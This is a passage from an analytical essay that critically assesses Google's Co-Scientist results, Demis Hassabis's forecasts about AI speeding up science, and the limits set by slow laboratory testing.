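Five drugs are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. Suppose two of the five were going to work no matter who chose them. Three of the ten possible pairs fall entirely within the system's three drugs, so a result this lopsided would happen by chance 30% of the time. Even if all three of the system's drugs had worked and neither of the expert's had, that would happen by chance 10% of the time, so no outcome with these five drugs could have met the usual 5% standard. The comparison also involved only one expert on one occasion, and he picked drugs by their prominence in the literature. If he had picked the three known antifibrotic drugs instead,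 all three would have worked, but the findings would not have been new.

A more damaging objection is that the system's suggestions were not new either. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist in 2025 that "the drugs identified are all well established to be antifibrotic."

The older literature largely supports him. In 1999 Niki and colleagues reported in *Hepatology* that trichostatin A, an HDAC inhibitor, kept rat liver cells from turning into myofibroblasts. In 2015 Ding and colleagues reported in *PNAS* that a BRD4 inhibitor limited and could reverse liver fibrosis in mice, and they called BRD4 a new therapeutic target. Both of the system's successful drug classes therefore had published support in the same organ and against the same cell type years before Co-Scientist existed. Google DeepMind partly concedes this, saying that only "a handful of papers" had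 previously linked one of the drugs to liver fibrosis.

The Stanford group added evidence from human tissue. Peltz built the organoids because rat cells and mice are poor guides to human fibrosis. Both drugs reduced fibrosis in the organoids and helped liver tissue regenerate, which makes vorinostat a more interesting candidate. The result confirms a known effect in a better model, and the system's contribution was to pick that effect out of a large literature. This is useful to a busy laboratory, but it falls short of the "novel" epigenetic targets that Google had described. Cheetham and Seshadri's standard that a new compound should be more than a trivial extension of a known one would also be useful for hypotheses.

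### Gene transfer between bacteria

The third case drew the most attention. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, studies how bacteria acquire genes from each other, one way that antibiotic resistance spreads. Some of these transfers depend on phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell, called a capsid, that holds its DNA, and usually a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which bacteria the phage can infect.

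Some stretches of bacterial DNA, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, spread by exploiting phages. One family of these islands makes its own capsids but no tails. Penadés's team had found nearly identical islands of this family in distantly related species, which was puzzling because each phage tail fits only a narrow range of hosts.

The team had solved the puzzle in the laboratory before Google got in touch. The islands' capsids leave the cell without tails, then pick up tails from whatever phages are around, including phages of other species. The tail determines where the DNA goes next.

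The researchers put the question to Co-Scientist before publishing this result. They had been pondering the topic for more than ten years, according to Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay on how to validate a coming wave of AI-generated ideas, dates the test to 2024. After two days the system returned five ranked explanations, the first of which was that the capsids can attach to the tails of many different phages. Penadés was startled enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

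Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) wrongly states that researchers had "since" demonstrated the hypothesis experimentally. The team already had the matching experimental result before the AI generated the hypothesis.

The main objection, raised by the writer David Gerard and quoted at length in ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), is that Co-Scientist had received a 2023 paper by Penadés's team with "a version of the hypothesis" in it. That paper, by Alqurainy and colleagues in *Cell Host & Microbe*, does contain much of the answer, since it established that the islands build their own capsids and take only the tails from phages. Anyone who has read it and then hears that the islands occur in many species will probably think of tails first.

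But the paper does not contain the full answer. In 2023 the team still thought that an island could only use tails from a phage infecting the same cell, which would have kept it within that phage's hosts. They got further by dropping this assumption. Penadés accepted the criticism in part. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," he told New Scientist, adding that the system had been able to put it all together. New Scientist suggested, less flatteringly, that the system may have reached the right answer because it overlooked the limit that had held the researchers back.

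Either way, Co-Scientist made a short step from a 2023 paper it had been given. The step was still useful, since experts had taken a long time to make it. But the ten years in the headlines are a poor comparison because they include the work that went into that paper.

A subtler weakness in the set-up is that the people who wrote the question knew the answer. Even if they tried to give nothing away, this knowledge would affect which background they thought relevant and which papers they attached. A scientist facing an open problem doesn't know which two papers matter. A fairer test would use questions about dozens of unpublished findings from many laboratories, written by people who had not seen the results, and would report failures as well as successes.

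Penadés gave another reply, which critics have mostly overlooked. In remarks quoted in the forum thread *sparks of original thought*, he said that the other four hypotheses also made sense and that his team had never thought of one of them. "We're now working on that," he said. If that idea holds up, it will be better evidence for the system than the famous match, because nobody will be able to say that the answer was already known when the question was asked.

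### From proposals to a furnace

*Nature* published the Co-Scientist paper alongside one on Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse that also analyses experimental data. Robin's developers had found potential drug targets too, but cautioned, according to Nature Asia, that such treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. The leukaemia and fibrosis drugs would also need these tests and trials.

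A commentary in Stuff on the two papers raised the limits of working from language alone. Such systems work mostly with what scientists have written, and much less with raw data. This fits the three cases well. The system was good at connecting published findings, and most of the connections it made were close to something already in print. It also misses whatever the literature leaves out, so an idea that five laboratories have tried and abandoned without publishing can look untested. According to the trade magazine Clinical Laboratory International, both teams want better access to negative and unpublished results and firmer links to automated laboratories.

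Google took a step towards such links in August 2026. Schmidgall and colleagues, in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), used an extended version of Co-Scientist to plan experiments in chemical vapour deposition, in which vapours react in a hot furnace and leave a thin solid film on a surface. The team wanted to grow single layers, each three atoms thick, of three semiconductors: molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide. The system adapted growth recipes to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, and all three materials grew at the first attempt.

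None of the three materials is new. Laboratories have grown them this way for more than a decade, so the experiment tested the recipe. This is worth testing because growth depends on temperatures, gas flows and the furnace's layout, and a recipe that works in one laboratory often fails in another. But three successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. It would also help to know how often an experienced grower succeeds on the first attempt with the same furnace.

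The team's more ambitious target was an MXene, one of a family of layered metal carbides and nitrides with possible uses in batteries and electronics. Chemists usually make the best-known one, a titanium carbide, by etching aluminium out of another compound with hydrofluoric acid, which is extremely dangerous. Co-Scientist designed a route with safer starting materials and helped carry it out using a semi-automated reactor, with people doing part of the work. The product was a layered solid with important structural similarities to the titanium carbide. The sample is promising, but Schmidgall and colleagues say that further experiments must confirm its atomic structure, so the route is not yet a proven way to make an MXene. The developers have therefore acknowledged the kind of limit that the A-Lab's critics raised when they objected to claims of success that went beyond what X-ray patterns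 could establish.

Another test of the Penadés type was more demanding. It used engineered *E. coli* that spread across a dish in different patterns depending on the dose of a chemical called IPTG. From a few images, Co-Scientist predicted the patterns across a range of doses, and its predictions matched unpublished measurements. A numerical prediction is less likely to match the results by luck or generous reading than a sentence about capsids and tails. But the task was also narrower, because Co-Scientist was given examples of the trend it had to fill in.

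The extended system can also write up its results. In a double-blind study, 30 specialists produced 450 reviews of papers it had generated from start to finish. Its checking modules reduced both plagiarism and hallucination, meaning invented facts or references. Anyone relying on such a paper still needs to know how many errors remain, because a single invented measurement can lead a laboratory to pursue an effect that does not exist.

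## What Demis Hassabis says AI will speed up, and what limits the speed

Co-Scientist adapted its furnace recipes in minutes, but the films still grew at the usual rate. Demis Hassabis has made several forecasts about how much AI will speed up science, and most of them depend on how much research time goes to planning experiments and how much to waiting for them to run. Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind until 5 August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he then became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also co-founded Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, and planned to spend more time there, so he has a commercial interest in his forecasts about drugs.

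### Drugs and disease

On CBS's *60 Minutes* in April 2025, Hassabis said that designing one drug takes an average of ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI could cut the time to "maybe months or maybe even weeks". When the interviewer asked about the end of disease, he said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so".

It usually takes about ten years to get from choosing a target in the body to an approved medicine, and trials in people take more than half of that time. If the work before the trials takes four years and AI cuts that to a month, the medicine still arrives after about six years. The forecast is therefore plausible for drug design, but not for the whole path unless the trials get faster too. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could help by matching patients to trials, which would shorten recruitment but not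 the time a drug takes to work.

Isomorphic could test the claim about design by publishing how long each of its drugs took to get from a drug target to a first patient. In January 2025 Hassabis hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year, but a year later the goal had slipped to the end of 2026. The forecast about disease is harder to test, because he did not say which diseases he meant or what would count as ending them.

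### New materials and superconductors

In the slides for his December 2024 Nobel lecture, Hassabis (2024) listed the GNoME paper as "Discovery of new materials". Eight months earlier, Cheetham and Seshadri had objected to the words "new" and "materials".

He was more tentative in a late 2025 interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry. According to a transcript on Versolexis, he said he would "love to do a room temperature superconductor and better batteries", and added, "I think that's on the cards", but gave no date. Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, but every confirmed one needs either very low temperatures or very high pressure. He called AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, the "big proof point", but put materials among the problems DeepMind was still exploring. This suggests he thinks AI for materials is promising but well short of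 what AlphaFold achieved.

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Hassabis says that a problem suits today's methods if it has a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a good simulator, and a clear quantity to maximize or minimize. He counts materials design among such problems. Finding stable materials fits these criteria, since GNoME could search for low-energy structures with DFT as its simulator. Finding useful ones fits less well, because a useful material has to meet several requirements at once and DFT can't check all of them.

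A room-temperature superconductor would be easy to recognize. Several independent laboratories would have to make it and measure both zero resistance and the expulsion of magnetic fields. A Korean team's 2023 claim for a compound called LK-99 failed this test within weeks. Finding more superconductors that work only at lower temperatures would not bear out Hassabis's claim, since thousands are already known. Chang (2026), in *Can Alibaba's AI transform superconducting materials discovery?*, reported four more from an Alibaba AI agent in July. Hassabis set no deadline, so continued failure to find a room-temperature superconductor would not prove him wrong.

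### Science at "digital speed"

Hassabis's broadest forecasts are about how much AI will help scientists. Fortune (2026) reported in February his view that AI had "crossed the watershed moment" at which models become useful assistants in high-level research. He told Manyika, in the conversation published in the winter/spring issue of an American Academy of Arts and Sciences journal, that over the next decade or so AI tools would make experts more efficient, "maybe ten times or one hundred times more".

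He made a similar forecast on a Royal Society panel, posted online in June as *AI and science with Demis Hassabis* (2026). In the transcript, he says that a future PhD student "could" produce as much as a whole laboratory used to. Jones reported this in *Demis Hassabis* as something AI "will" do.

On the same panel he explained that "science at digital speed" covers how fast a system produces an answer, how fast the answer reaches other scientists, and how far AI speeds up discovery itself. AlphaFold is strong evidence for the first two. It predicts an average protein's structure in seconds, and DeepMind put about 200 million structures in a free database that more than 3 million researchers have used. A new laboratory method can take ten years to spread that far. Hassabis said only that we are seeing "the beginnings" of AI speeding up discovery itself.

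AlphaFold's speed also depended on its training data, about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over three or four decades. Chemists have no comparable record of which syntheses work and which fail.

Paul Nurse, a Nobel-winning biologist on the panel, gave a more mixed account. Machine learning has cut image analysis in his laboratory from days to minutes, and AlphaFold lets his group check ideas quickly. But he finds AI literature surveys boring and does not consider language models creative. Hassabis agreed that choosing the right question is harder than answering it, and that current systems can't make that choice.

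That is hard to reconcile with *AI is transforming science* (Manyika and Hassabis, 2026), an article he co-wrote four months earlier. It said that Co-Scientist had "independently proposed the same hypotheses researchers had spent years developing", and gave drug repurposing and antibiotic resistance as examples. This roughly describes the Penadés case, although the system had help from his team's 2023 paper, but not the leukaemia and liver work, in which laboratories tested the system's suggestions afterwards.

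### What "accelerate" can mean

A claim that AI accelerates science can mean that researchers get more candidates per day, get from a question to a tested answer sooner, or produce more useful results per year. Google's evidence is mostly about candidates and computer analysis. In *Gemini for Science*, which announced a set of research tools in May 2026, Kohli and Matias describe software that scores thousands of variations of a program in parallel and analyses that take minutes rather than hours. Even if these gains are real, they may not produce laboratory results much sooner.

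Suppose a project takes 100 days, 20 to come up with an idea and 80 to test it. If AI produces the idea instantly, the project takes 80 days, which is 1.25 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. To make the project ten times as fast, the laboratory would also have to cut the testing from 80 days to 10.

The best reply to this objection is that most experiments fail, and AI might propose ideas that fail less often. Suppose one idea in ten works. The laboratory then needs ten projects on average for each success, or 1,000 days. Instant ideas reduce that to 800. If three in ten of the AI's ideas work, the laboratory needs only 3.3 tests per success, which takes about 267 days. It now gets successes 3.75 times as fast as before, although no single test has become any quicker. With these timings,

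speed-up = 1.25 × new success rate / old success rate.

Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, a field where one idea in ten already works can gain at most 12.5 times. To reach Hassabis's tenfold gain, eight ideas in ten would have to work. A hundredfold gain is possible only where at most one idea in 80 works today, which is plausible for drug screening but not for much of chemistry. The gain disappears if only 8% of the AI's ideas work, compared with 10% before.

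In the Florida crystal experiments, the chemists could have made the same eight compounds in 11 attempts instead of 34 if they had used their filters from the start. The gain would probably be smaller for a new set of targets.

A higher success rate is useful only if the results are also worth having. The easiest way to raise it is to propose ideas close to what people already know, as Co-Scientist did with the liver drugs. Google DeepMind acknowledges this problem in its July 2026 essay *Conjecture Machines*, which says that agents tuned for caution drift towards familiar ideas, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes. The essay also calls reliable confidence estimates for open-ended scientific reasoning an unsolved problem. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, so biologists know where to trust it. A laboratory choosing among fifty hypotheses would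 need something similar.

### What scientists report so far

In *Conjecture Machines*, DeepMind agrees with much of what its critics say. It says that ideas are becoming easy to produce while tests remain "costly and slow", and that the gap between them is widening in most fields. Mathematics is the main exception, since a computer can check a formal proof. DeepMind concludes that "the lab sets the pace" for much of the rest of science.

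The best data come from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The 637 scientists surveyed in the US and UK reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average and putting most of that time back into research. If someone now does 47 hours' worth of work in a 40-hour week, they are about 1.2 times as productive. That is far below ten times, though it doesn't refute a forecast for the next decade.

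Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's work. For someone in that group who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. A growing backlog is good evidence that AI produces more hypotheses, but it doesn't show whether they are better or worse than the old ones or whether they lead to more discoveries. The respondents also reported a shift towards safer questions, which is a reason to interpret any rise in success rates cautiously.

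Hall notes that the survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and the hours saved are the scientists' own estimates. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) has a similar problem. It reports that 98% of its survey respondents expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but it draws on scientists who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a sceptical response to the Co-Scientist and Robin papers, accepts that both systems did in hours the kind of reading and analysis that takes a team weeks or months. There is little dispute, then, that AI saves time on this work, but nobody has yet measured how many more useful results a laboratory gets in a year because of it.

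### Building faster laboratories

One way to speed up testing is to automate it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it would open its first automated laboratory in the UK in 2026. The laboratory would research materials, including superconductors. Robots would make and measure "hundreds of materials per day", and Gemini would be built into the system. Artem Mishchenko, a materials physicist, has led the laboratory's creation since November 2025, according to the University of Manchester's *Prof. Artem Mischenko*. In an undated job advertisement, Google DeepMind says that it "is establishing" the laboratory. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public announcement that it had opened, and DeepMind had published no results from it.

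Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who co-led GNoME, left Google DeepMind and founded Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, a former research leader at OpenAI. The company launched publicly in September 2025 with $300 million in funding. It is building automated laboratories so that its AI can learn from its own experiments, including the failures. GNoME lacked this kind of evidence, though Cubuk has not disowned the project. One of the company's first goals is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures.

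Existing laboratories give some idea of what to expect. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that Berkeley's A-Lab now works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. People still choose the direction of research, improve the machines and verify the results. When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix it from bed. The correction to the A-Lab's first big paper shows why verification matters most. The robots made the samples quickly, but outside chemists needed much longer to identify them.

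James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation mostly works for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. Robots can run a hundred cell cultures at once, which gives more results per year, but each culture still takes days or weeks to grow, so someone waiting for one particular result gains much less.

DeepMind's planned capacity of 200 synthesis attempts a day would be enough to test a random sample of GNoME's 380,000 predicted crystals, which has not yet been done. Trying every crystal once would take more than five years, but a random sample of 200 would take about a day of robot time, plus the time chemists needed to check the products.
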